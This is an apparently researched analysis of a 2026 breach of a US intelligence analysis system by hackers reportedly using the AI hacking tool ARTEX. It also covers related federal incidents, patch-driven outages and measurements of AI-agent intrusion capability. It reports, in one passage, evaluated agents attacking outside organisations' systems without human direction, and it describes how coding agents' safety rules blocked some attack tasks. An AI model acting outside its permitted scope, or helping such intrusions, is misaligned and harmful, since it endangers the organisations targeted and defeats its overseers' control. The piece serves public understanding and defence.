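The denial is very weak evidence of innocence, because China would probably have issued it whether or not it was guilty. It responded in much the same way in August to the Justice Department's accusations in the Nanjing case. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) quotes Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, as rejecting the accusations for lack of evidence. A court had authorised the seizure of the domains, although the department later had to correct part of its announcement.

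Lin also called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire" and accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center. Neither claim, even if true, is evidence of who broke into the analysis system. But the demand for evidence is reasonable, and independent researchers would make it too.

### Why agencies withhold evidence

Publishing evidence can reveal how an agency obtained it. If US intelligence had secretly gained access to the hackers' server, quoting a single command from it might alert them to the access. They would then abandon the server, and the agency could no longer use it to monitor their next operation.

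This happened to some extent after hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014. The FBI blamed North Korea 25 days after the attack became public, but many security specialists found its published evidence thin. The officials did have better evidence than they had shown. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years, and that what it saw there had helped persuade President Obama.

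A government may also have diplomatic reasons to say nothing. After the theft of the OPM files in 2015, the Obama administration decided not to blame China formally. The Washington Post reported that officials were reluctant to reveal their evidence and regarded the theft as traditional espionage, which the United States also practises. Donald Trump expressed a similar view of the recent break-ins, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Pavithran. A president who takes that position may see little benefit in a formal accusation.

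These are good reasons for silence, but they would apply whether the evidence was weak or strong, so the silence should not make anyone more or less confident that China was responsible. Officials also have an interest in blaming a powerful state, because losing data to a foreign intelligence service is less embarrassing than losing it to a small gang with a free tool.

### What would settle it

An indictment would be the clearest step. Prosecutors would have to name people or a company, describe what they did and persuade a grand jury that there was probable cause. In the Sony case, the Justice Department released a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer in September 2018. It traced email accounts, servers and code shared across several attacks, and resolved many of the earlier doubts. But this took almost four years. A grand jury also hears only the prosecution's side, and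 suspects in China are unlikely to appear before an American court, so a defence lawyer might never test the evidence.

A joint advisory like October's advisory on Chinese hackers could come sooner. Foreign partners' signatures would add some credibility if those partners had examined the evidence themselves. The advisory would settle this case only if it linked at least one trace from the analysis system to a known group, rather than just describing in general how Chinese hackers use ARTEX.

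The third possibility is that independent security companies publish matching infrastructure. Microsoft's account of Storm-0940 is a useful model because it gave dates and numbers of failed logins, and linked the password spraying to the ConnectWise attack through shared servers. Other companies could check those claims against their own records. Similar work helped in the Olympic case. Andy Greenberg recounted in Wired how Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, set the confusing code aside and traced the attackers' servers to a web address that the FBI had published in a 2016 alert about attacks on US election boards.

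Researchers can already try this with the addresses the FBI published on 5 December, but they lack a dated trace from the analysis system itself. If an agency released one, and two companies with separate records connected it to the same Chinese group, there would be little doubt about who the hackers were. A match with Onyx Sleet's servers, or an offer to sell the stolen data on a criminal forum, would be strong evidence against the officials' view.

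## The other federal incidents of November and whether they were connected

Officials were less certain about who broke into the FBI and the Agriculture Department than about who broke into the analysis system. A third agency, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau FinCEN, disclosed a break-in on the evening of 24 November. All this happened within two weeks of the outages that had already alarmed many Americans. The evidence suggests a mixture of technical faults and break-ins, some of them possibly related, rather than one large attack.

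### The FBI's crime database

Police officers use the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) to check, for example, whether a driver is wanted or a car is stolen. Sources told CNN and then the Associated Press that hackers attacked the NCIC on Thursday 19 November, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). In the Associated Press story that ABC News published as *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026), the source spoke only of an "apparent hack" that the FBI was investigating.

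The FBI did not answer Greig's questions, and its director, Kash Patel, would not discuss the hack during the investigation. Clayton, who heads ODNI, gave the clearest official acknowledgement. The Straits Times reports that when an ABC interviewer pressed him about the database on 22 November, he said of the FBI that "they have an incident". An incident could be anything from a blocked attempt to a large theft, so Clayton confirmed less than the headlines claimed.

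President Trump said he had been briefed and suggested that the breach might let the public see investigative files about him. But the breached database, NCIC, is mainly an index of warrants, missing people and stolen property, and the FBI keeps its case files in a separate system. Either Trump misunderstood the briefing or the hackers reached more than the press has reported.

Nobody has said publicly how the hackers got in. Thousands of police agencies connect to NCIC, so the hackers may have used one agency's account. That kind of break-in doesn't require a state's involvement or an AI tool. In 2022 two young members of an extortion group used a police officer's stolen password to enter a federal law-enforcement portal, and both later pleaded guilty.

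The earlier incident in Greig's headline was a September breach of the FBI's job site, although the headline could suggest that hackers had breached NCIC twice. A criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into the site and allegedly stole information on every FBI employee. Police have since arrested several people. No source connects that theft with ARTEX or the November break-ins, but a list of FBI staff would help anyone who wanted to send them convincing malicious emails.

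### The Agriculture Department

The Agriculture Department knew about its incident at least three days before the reported date of the FBI attack. On Monday 16 November, Chris Rottler, a technology official, told staff by email that the department's security centre had "uncovered a security incident". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported on the email three days later in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*, but could not establish who was responsible or whether the intruder had taken any data.

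Staff had to reset large numbers of passwords, and many applications were offline for several days, according to Inland News Today's *USDA cyber breach adds to growing US tech turmoil* (2026), which summarises the original reporting. The affected tools handled payments to farmers, crop insurance and loan applications.

The repair seems to have caused much of this disruption. Applications store the passwords they use to log in to their databases, so if staff change a database's password, every application with the old one stops working until somebody updates it. The number of tools that went offline is therefore a poor guide to how many the hackers entered.

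It also leaves the hackers' aim unclear. ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had affected a tool for farmer payments, which may just mean that the tool went down during the resets. But Gulf News' *US Agriculture Department, FBI breached by hackers* (2026) reports that the department told employees hackers had targeted a payment system. If so, theft is an obvious possible motive, because someone who controls such a system might redirect the money. A foreign intelligence service would have less use for a payment system, though the records could help the service identify people.

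The password resets are weak evidence of ARTEX. The tool's agents often steal credentials, but security teams replace passwords after many kinds of break-in.

### FinCEN

FinCEN collects the reports that banks must file when they suspect money laundering or other financial crime. On 24 November it posted a notice on its filing website saying that it was investigating an incident that "resulted in unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" and had taken some systems offline as a precaution. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) quotes the notice at length. The notice is the firmest confirmation of any of the November break-ins, because the agency published it under its own name.

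*FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reports that FinCEN had not identified the systems involved, the method, the culprit or the length of the intrusion, or said whether the intruder took or changed any data. The filing website stayed up, but FinCEN extended deadlines for affected filers to 30 December, according to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A FinCEN spokesperson told Greig that the FBI and CISA were helping with the investigation, and that investigators had found no evidence of a breach of the database of bank reports or the database of companies' true owners. If that holds, it is important, because banks file reports on suspicion, and the reports database therefore contains damaging claims about people who may have done nothing wrong. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and its partners published stories based on about 2,100 leaked reports, which described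 more than $2 trillion in transactions. But the assurance about the databases came within about a day of the notice, and investigators could still find evidence of a breach.

The evidence does not support accounts that place FinCEN among the victims of the analysis-system breach. The New York Times named the CIA, ODNI and NGA but not FinCEN, whose notice describes access to its own systems. Greig mentions ARTEX only in connection with the CIA breach, and Otto writes that it is unclear whether the two incidents are related.

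The confusion probably arose because the first version of the New York Times article mentioned unnamed "other government agencies", and FinCEN announced its incident a few hours later. FinCEN also calls itself a financial intelligence unit, which readers could mistake for a spy agency.

Loose wording about dates made the two incidents seem closer in time than they were. Otto writes that FinCEN announced its incident on the day the CIA and ODNI "discovered" theirs, but the agencies already knew about their breach when the press reported it that day. Greig described the FinCEN incident as the end of a "whirlwind Tuesday" of breaches. ThreatRoundup then cited The Record, where Greig works, for the claim that other spy agencies were reportedly hit the same day.

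China is also a reasonable suspect for any break-in at the Treasury because of an earlier one. Greig writes that in 2024 hackers reached computers used by Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary, and that prosecutors later charged Chinese nationals. But the earlier breach isn't evidence of who carried out this one.

### The outages

The outages began before any of the federal break-ins became public. Microsoft 365 failed on Thursday 12 November, and people in more than 70 countries reported problems with Outlook, according to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026). The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country for hours, in what Kuo calls its longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 16 November, customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks had trouble reaching their accounts. The NSA's internal classified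 network went down on 17 November.

Stanton reported in Newsweek that Microsoft blamed a technical fault and that officials traced the grounding of aircraft to networking equipment. The NSA said its problems began during scheduled maintenance but did not explain what went wrong. On 18 November, federal officials told Congress that the outages appeared to come from technical problems and maintenance, not from a coordinated attack.

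Starks nevertheless included the NSA in a list of "intrusions" at security agencies in his CyberScoop article on the analysis system. This was probably a slip, because no official or source has said that anyone broke into the NSA's systems. His sentence links to an article about outages. CyberScoop had separately reported a growing consensus that patching caused those outages, and that administration officials said cyberattacks were not directly to blame.

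The NSA's denial alone should not settle the matter, because the agency would have reasons to hide a successful attack on a classified network. But unnamed sources told reporters the same thing, so a cover-up would have to include them. The failure of an isolated, classified network also does not suggest an attack from outside, since such networks still need maintenance, which can go wrong.

### The patching explanation

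AI tools have made it much quicker and cheaper to find flaws in software, so companies and agencies have to install more patches to fix them. A bad patch can cause an outage. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

A patch can break other programs that rely on the one it changes. Suppose a bank's payment software sends requests to a login service in an old format. A patch makes the service reject that format because attackers can abuse it, and the payment software can no longer log anyone in. With enough time, the bank's staff would test the patch on a copy of the system, notice the problem and update the payment software before patching the live system. If attackers may already be exploiting the flaw, the bank has to choose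 between a hurried update and leaving customers exposed.

A faulty software update can cause widespread damage without any attack. In July 2024 an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that patching was causing short-term disruption and that the country was "not under systemic attack" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter*). Banks and the NSA also linked outages to rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026), written for Fortune, reached a similar conclusion a day after the magazine ran a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets being "under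 attack from rogue AI".

Nicole Perlroth, a journalist who has long covered cybersecurity, wrote in a thread reposted by Rajan Menon that what she was hearing did not contradict the official line that bad updates had caused most of the trouble. She also wrote that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use by attackers had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin on average a week before disclosure. That average does not show how many flaws are first exploited after disclosure, when a patch can still help. If attackers exploit one flaw 51 days before disclosure and two others 10 and 20 days after, the average is minus seven days, yet a quick patch would still have helped with two of the three.

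The patching explanation is convincing in general but less well established for individual outages. Faulty networking equipment could have failed without a patch. The NSA's "scheduled routine maintenance" does not sound like an emergency fix, although organisations often save urgent patches for the next maintenance period. Officials claimed only that AI-found flaws had played a part in some cases. To confirm the explanation, the organisations would have to say which updates they had installed and what those updates broke.

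### Optimizely

Hackers also carried out a large attack on private companies during the outages. On 16 November they exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service that lets companies test different versions of their web pages. According to Stanton, they put malicious code on websites associated with at least 178 organisations, including CNN, Zoom and Equifax. Kuo writes that the code was designed to steal credit card details.

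A service like Optimizely is an efficient target because its customers build its code into their own pages, and visitors' browsers run that code when they open a page. A hacker who changes the code can reach visitors to many websites without breaking into the companies that own them. The figure of 178 is therefore the number of organisations whose sites carried the code. It does not measure how many internal networks hackers entered or how many visitors typed in a card number.

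Nobody has reported evidence that the Optimizely hackers used ARTEX, and their apparent interest in card numbers suggests they were ordinary criminals. The attack resembles the ConnectWise case because the hackers went through a supplier, but criminals used this method long before ARTEX existed. In 2018 hackers altered a script on British Airways' website and collected the card details of hundreds of thousands of customers.

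### One campaign, several hackers or chance

| Incident | Type | Reported ARTEX link | Source of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysis system, reported 24 November | Intrusion | Yes | Unnamed people in November, and officials in December |
| FBI crime database, reportedly 19 November | Intrusion | Likely | Some officials and experts, 4 December |
| Agriculture Department, discovered by 16 November | Intrusion, with outages during the repair | Likely | Some officials and experts, 4 December |
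| FBI job site, September | Intrusion | None | None |
| FinCEN, announced 24 November | Intrusion | None | None |
| Optimizely, 16 November | Intrusion | None | None |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Outage | None | None |
| Air grounding, 13 November | Outage | None | None |
| Banks, 16 November | Outage | None | None |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | Outage | None | None |

Only three of the ten incidents have a reported link to ARTEX, and all three links come from anonymous sources. The case for a single campaign therefore applies at most to the breaches of the analysis system, the FBI database and the Agriculture Department.

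Constantin relays a suspicion that China-linked hackers were behind all three break-ins, and the timing offers some support for it. If the FBI attack took place on 19 November, and Fox News's sources were right that the CIA and ODNI breaches came on the same day, the hackers entered the analysis system that day too. Vapor Panda's much larger campaign suggests that a single group could manage this with ARTEX. But the Agriculture Department had found its intruder by 16 November, so the three break-ins were not simultaneous.

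Even if China-linked hackers carried out all three break-ins, they may not have belonged to one group. As an invented example, suppose each break-in independently has an 80% chance of being China-linked. The chance that all three are China-linked is then about 51%. If each China-linked break-in is equally likely to be the work of any of three Chinese groups, the chance that one of those groups carried out all three is about 6%. The true chance could be much higher, because a group that attacks many agencies at once is likely to be behind several of the break-ins. Shared traces, such as the same rented server, would show that the break-ins were connected, but officials have not published any.

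Several unconnected hackers could also have used ARTEX in the same week. Both spies and criminals use it, though Perlroth exaggerated when she wrote that tools like it had reached "every third tier nation state, cybercriminal and digital arsonist". The targets would suit different hackers, since spies would want analysts' searches, thieves might go after farm payments, and both could use a police database to find out whether the authorities were looking for someone.

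These hackers would not have needed to coordinate. When a company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack organisations that have not yet installed the patch. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one day each month, so many attackers start at about the same time. November's unusually large number of fixes would have given them more flaws to choose from while agencies were struggling to keep up. The fixes could therefore have led to both the outages and the break-ins, even though no attack caused the outages.

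Chance is a weaker explanation for the whole cluster, but it remains possible. Federal agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in the 2023 financial year, according to the White House budget office, most of them minor and only 11 major. Clayton was right that such incidents are common, but whether chance explains the cluster depends on how often serious ones become public.

Four federal break-ins came to light or reportedly took place in the nine days from 16 to 24 November. If serious break-ins normally occur twice a month, independently of one another, a given nine-day period would contain four or more only about 0.3% of the time, or roughly once every eight years. If they occur once a week, the chance is about 4%, or one or two such clusters a year. Greig lists cyberattacks in 2026 at the Defense, Transportation and Justice departments and the federal bankruptcy courts, so the usual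 rate has probably risen, though nobody has published a reliable figure. A higher rate would make clusters more common even if the break-ins were unconnected.

Heavier reporting probably made this cluster of incidents look larger. The Agriculture Department's incident became public through a leaked email about password resets, and FinCEN's through a notice on a website that mainly banks use. In a quieter month, only the specialist press might have covered them. But the country was already worried about outages, and Jamaica Observer's *FBI, US Dept of Agriculture breached by hackers* (2026) covered the Agriculture Department and FBI incidents together, though it said it was unclear whether they were related.

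The three incidents with a reported ARTEX link could plausibly be a single campaign or the work of several separate users of the tool. The officials' tentative view of the FBI and Agriculture Department cases slightly favours one campaign. There is no comparable reason to include the FinCEN incident in it. The FBI was already investigating both that incident and the attack on its own database, so it could have compared the traces. Ten days after FinCEN's notice, the officials who linked three break-ins to China apparently did not count the FinCEN incident among them.

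## How much difference the AI made

No technical account of the breach has been published, so outsiders cannot tell which steps AI agents carried out, how long those steps took, or what a human operator decided. Any lesson about AI from this breach depends on anonymous reports that the hackers used ARTEX and on what investigators have learned from other attacks.

Specialists who have studied those attacks broadly agree that agents work quickly and cheaply, but disagree about whether this is a new kind of threat or more of an old one. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News that there was "nothing new under the sun" in the flaws that ARTEX exploits, but also that would-be hackers now "only need the intent to be successful".

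### The case that AI changes the threat

On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described attacks with these tools as "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) recounts an example that Eric Loui of CrowdStrike gave at a conference in November. A hacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an LLM agent to find a way in, without telling it which services to attack or how to survey them. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a programming mistake that lets an outsider send commands to a website's database.

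How much this speed matters depends on how quickly the defenders respond. If a security team takes a day to notice an intruder and shut them out, an agent that needs three hours to reach the data succeeds where a human who needs three days fails. If the team takes two months, both succeed and the AI has not changed the outcome. Speed probably did help the attackers during the two days that ConnectWise spent tracing its intruder.

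Loui stressed how rudimentary the hacker's instructions were, which suggests that attacks now require less skill. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian told ABC News that even his grandmother could use ARTEX. Short instructions show that the agent needed little direction, but not that the hacker was a beginner, since an expert might have typed the same thing to save time. Somebody also had to set up the software, choose a victim and know what to do with the access, and a beginner could fail at any of those.

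### Many targets at once

The argument from numbers is stronger because it holds even if agents are no better than humans at breaking into any one system. In an invented example, each target has a 2% chance of being breached. A small human team that tries 10 targets has about an 18% chance of breaching at least one (1 − 0.98^10). An attacker whose agents try 300 targets has about a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.98^300) and can expect to breach six.

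The example assumes that the targets are independent, so success or failure against one doesn't change the odds against the others. Real targets often share software. In the extreme case, all 300 run the same product, and the 2% is the chance that the attacker has a working method against it. The average is still six successes, but the attacker now has a 2% chance of getting into all 300 and a 98% chance of getting into none. Most campaigns probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

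Attacking many systems mainly helps an attacker who will settle for any victim. Someone who wants one particular system still has a 2% chance per attempt, although agents can keep trying, for instance each time a company announces a new flaw. After 35 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be just over 50%.

If the hackers wanted only the analysis system, the number of targets ARTEX can handle explains very little about the breach, and the tool's persistence may explain more. If the system was one of several hundred targets, it may have been breached simply because some of them were bound to be. The officials' belief that AI made several quick intrusions possible fits a broad campaign somewhat better than an attack on a single target.

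Cheaper attacks also make more targets worth attacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on people who misused its Claude models, argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the likely gains largely unchanged. Suppose a company's data is worth $20,000 to a thief and an attack has a 2% chance of working. Each attempt is worth $400 on average, so the thief would lose money by paying a skilled hacker $2,000 but profit by running an AI agent for $50. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) drew the same conclusion about businesses that had seemed too unimportant to attract hackers.

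A foreign intelligence service would have had good reason to spend months of skilled work on the analysis system long before ARTEX existed. The cost argument therefore explains attacks on obscure companies, or perhaps on the Agriculture Department, better than it explains this breach.

### The case that AI speeds up familiar attacks

On 24 November, the day the breach became public, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence authority, published a more measured view. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC identified ARTEX as the tool getting the most attention and named five others. The NCSC also stated that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good ordinary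 security could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC credited the tools with working faster than human attackers, searching exhaustively, learning instantly from failures and costing little to run at scale. It also said they were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be designed to be stealthier.

Earlier reporting supports the NCSC's view. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. If AI-assisted attacks were rising at the same time, the attackers were probably using many old flaws that nobody had fixed. Part of the reported rise may also come from victims learning to recognise tools like ARTEX in attacks they would once have taken for ordinary hacking.

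The NCSC used stronger language in early December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), but that post is about frontier models, the most capable available. The November post described attackers who combined hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The claim that AI only speeds up familiar attacks may therefore hold for this autumn's attacks but not for next year's.

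Joe Lin of Twenty warned that users of these tools give up stealth for speed. He told Nextgov that they are also "trading off on depth", Constantin reports. An intruder with time to study a network can learn which files matter, who reads them and how to return if somebody closes the first way in. An agent that copies whatever it can reach in an hour may miss these things. In the analysis system, it might have overlooked the analysts' search records.

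*Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 1 December 2026) reported that Amazon executives think attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. This view can be reconciled with those of Lin and the NCSC, because a trace can be obvious to an investigator who knows where to look and still go unnoticed at the time. For example, an agent that signs in with a stolen credential sends much the same requests as a company's own automated software, and the recognisable part may be a few lines in a log with millions of entries.

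Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, went further that week and spoke of attacks unfolding in seconds (Knight, 2026, *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*). He was also promoting an Amazon product for checking how AI agents behave. Single steps can take seconds, but the complete break-ins that investigators have timed took much longer, such as the one in Argentina, which took 90 minutes.

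People also still decide whom to attack. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the FBI said in its notice of 5 December that humans pick the targets and supervise the agents. The NCSC similarly judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, that AI was unlikely to change the goals of hostile groups. If so, the analysis system was attacked because someone wanted its contents, and ARTEX can at most explain how they got in.

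Humans have controlled the targeting in the attacks seen so far, but agents can also choose targets themselves. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software flaws up to 7 November, describes an episode from July in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating turned to other organisations' systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in those systems. The AI company Hugging Face and the evaluation group METR independently confirmed the episode.

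### What Anthropic's cases add

Anthropic can examine what hackers asked Claude to do, whereas victims and outside researchers usually have to infer this from the results.

The first large case of AI-orchestrated hacking was the 2025 campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the discovery to mid-September that year and calls the operation a "fundamental shift". Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. However, Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to use some of the time they had saved to check its results.

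In the report of September 2026, which covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic says that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It measures the contribution of AI by speed, scale and depth. Several of its cases support the view that AI changes the threat:

- Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
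- One French-speaking activist went after 42 political organisations, media outlets and their suppliers, and got inside at least 14.
- A Chinese-speaking group whose members included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month.
- A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If they did, the agents rebuilt it until they no longer did.

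The Russian case is a good answer to Lin. ARTEX is noisy because its developer built it for testers, who have permission to be in the systems they test. A patient group can use AI to become quieter, and would then be harder for researchers to catch. The known cases may therefore make AI-assisted hackers seem noisier than they are.

The students' work and the activist's campaign weaken Meyers's claim that there is nothing new. The activist used Claude to develop an attack that got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common system for running websites. Anthropic nevertheless calls the attacks in the report familiar and says none depended on an entirely novel technique. Both statements can be true, because a new flaw can belong to a well-known type. But an unknown flaw is still worse for website owners than a known one, because they have no patch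 to install.

Other findings support the more cautious view. The attackers mostly relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, in which a hacker tricks someone into giving up a password or other access. Humans kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Anthropic also notes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations that a person directed at every step, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

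A Russian-speaking criminal found a method that worked against one AI company and repeated it, with slight changes, against about thirty in roughly four days. The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed, although the criminal stole other companies' keys to AI services. This is what one would expect, since trying many targets produces some victims but not necessarily the one the attacker wants.

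These cases cannot show how much AI usually contributes. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse. It defines "uplift" as the additional harm caused with AI compared with without it, but nobody observed the same attackers working without AI. Its evidence also comes from the use of Claude, while most of the ARTEX installations that researchers examined ran on Chinese models. Anthropic also has some interest in portraying its models as powerful and itself as vigilant.

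A broader sample supports one part of its argument. Anthropic (2026) separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The results challenged the assumption that a hacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, is a good guide to how dangerous they are. One would expect this if an LLM can supply skills that a hacker lacks, though the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

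### A controlled test

Reports of real attacks leave out many failures that a controlled test counts, because victims seldom investigate failed attempts. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a study from September, tested whether agents could install and keep a foothold, as an intruder does after breaking in. Each agent had three separate attempts at each of 203 tasks and passed a task if any attempt worked.

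| Model and harness | Tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-pro, standard research harness | 77 of 203 | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.2, standard research harness | 64 of 203 | 31.5% |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Code | 66 of 203 | 32.5% |

These models are relevant because attackers have used both families with ARTEX, although most of the DeepSeek installations the FBI described ran the cheaper Flash models. Even with three attempts, the agents failed at more than six tasks in ten. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 70% at the first of the study's six levels to about 41% at the last. These results support Lin's point that the tools sacrifice depth, at least for these models.

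The success rate for a single attempt is lower than the table suggests. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a single DeepSeek attempt would have worked about 15% of the time, since three such attempts give a 38% chance of at least one success. If instead the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the rate would be 38%. The true average is between the two. A human intruder who fails two times in three may set off an alarm and lose the target, but an attacker with hundreds of targets can accept those losses.

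Switching GLM to a different harness changed its total by only two tasks. This suggests that the harness doesn't make most of the difference, but the evidence is weak because both harnesses are general-purpose, while ARTEX comes with hacking tools and divides work among its agents.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much built-in safety rules obstruct an attacker. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex CLI, blocked all three attempts on 22 of the 203 tasks (about 11%), and Anthropic's Claude Code did so on six (about 3%). The rules may have stopped individual attempts on other tasks too, but an attacker who could try again would not have been completely blocked on those.

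The scores alone do not show how much AI adds, because measuring that requires a comparison with human hackers on the same tasks. A skilled person might pass nearly all of the tasks in a week, or only half.

### Measurements that would separate the two views

Much of the disagreement comes from missing figures that investigators could in principle collect. The table shows which results would favour each view.

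| Measurement | AI changes the threat | AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions per intrusion | Few after the choice of target | Many, especially inside the network |
| Time to detection | Agents usually reach the data first | Noise usually exposes them in time |
| Success against well-maintained systems | Rising as models improve | Rare and steady |
| Flaws used | A growing share had no patch | Nearly all had a patch |
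| Results of beginners | Close to those of experts with the same tool | Far behind |

Attackers have left transcripts of their AI agents' work on exposed servers, and investigators could count the human decisions in them. They would have to separate important decisions from routine ones, because a hacker who approves 50 actions without reading them contributes less than one who redirects the agents once at the right moment. The 2025 espionage case is one of the few with a published figure, an estimated four to six decision points.

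Time to detection is useful only when compared with the time the intruder needed. Microsoft put one group's time to gain privileged access at under three hours. The comparison also requires knowing how long that group's victims took to notice, and whether they noticed before the attackers copied anything.

The success rate of attacks on well-maintained systems is probably the most important thing to measure, because it would test the NCSC's claim that good security would prevent nearly all of these attacks. The agency bases that claim on the incidents it has seen, and organisations that resist an attack are less likely to report one. Security companies could get better evidence by taking a list of everyone a campaign targeted, such as the more than 200 organisations in the Vapor Panda case, and comparing the break-in rates of those that had installed their patches and those that had not.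 If the rates were 1% with patches and 10% without, maintenance would still be working, but if they were 8% and 10%, the NCSC's claim would look much weaker.

Experiments are the best way to measure the effect of skill. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested agents on moving from one machine to another in a controlled network. They compared agents that acted on their own, agents that first wrote their own plan and agents that followed an expert's plan. If following an expert's plan improves an agent's results only slightly, the expert's skill adds little. A further experiment could give beginners and professionals the same tool and compare how far each group gets.

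A suitable test network already exists. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network in which an agent must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so researchers can see where an agent stops. Each model gets five runs of up to 100 million tokens. In one real intrusion that CrowdStrike studied, the agents used about 14 times as many tokens on planning alone, so a test with this budget could underestimate a determined attacker.

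Knowing which flaw or credential let the hackers into the analysis system would best show how much difference the AI made. If they used a flaw that had been patched months earlier, a human could have used it too, and AI probably affected when the break-in happened more than whether it did. If an AI agent found a previously unknown flaw, the AI's contribution would be much larger.

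## Who led the response and whether the government was prepared

No agency has said publicly who led the response to the breach. Formally, ODNI should have led it, though it was one of the three agencies whose information was exposed. ODNI's director, Jay Clayton, also became acting national cyber director on 22 November, two days before the breach became public. Critics say the administration has weakened federal cyber defence by cutting staff at CISA, but CISA has little authority over intelligence agencies' systems.

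### Who does what

| Office | Main job | Likely part in this case |
|---|---|---|
| National cyber director | Advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across the government | Coordination only, since the office does not run other agencies' networks |
| CISA | Helps civilian agencies defend their networks and can order them to fix flaws | Advice and shared warnings |
| FBI | Investigates intruders | Criminal and counter-intelligence investigation |
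| ODNI | Coordinates the defence of the intelligence agencies' systems | Formal lead, as well as a victim |
| Each agency's own security staff | Monitor and repair the agency's systems | Most of the practical work |

The government's 2016 cyber incident plan made the director of national intelligence responsible for coordinating the response when hackers attack intelligence agencies' systems. For most other federal agencies, CISA helps the victim recover while the FBI pursues the intruder, as both did for FinCEN.

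The division comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. It lets the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, issue binding security orders to civilian agencies, but it exempts "national security systems". An unclassified system can qualify for the exemption if its use involves intelligence activities, unless it is a routine administrative system such as payroll. A system that CIA analysts use to study foreign targets very probably qualifies. A 2022 presidential memorandum lets the NSA issue emergency orders for national security systems.

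### The removal of Sean Cairncross

President Trump removed Sean Cairncross as national cyber director on 19 November, a week after the outages began. Two days earlier, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had called on the administration to brief lawmakers about the outages. Reuters' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism* (2026) described the dismissal as the administration's first major personnel move since the outages.

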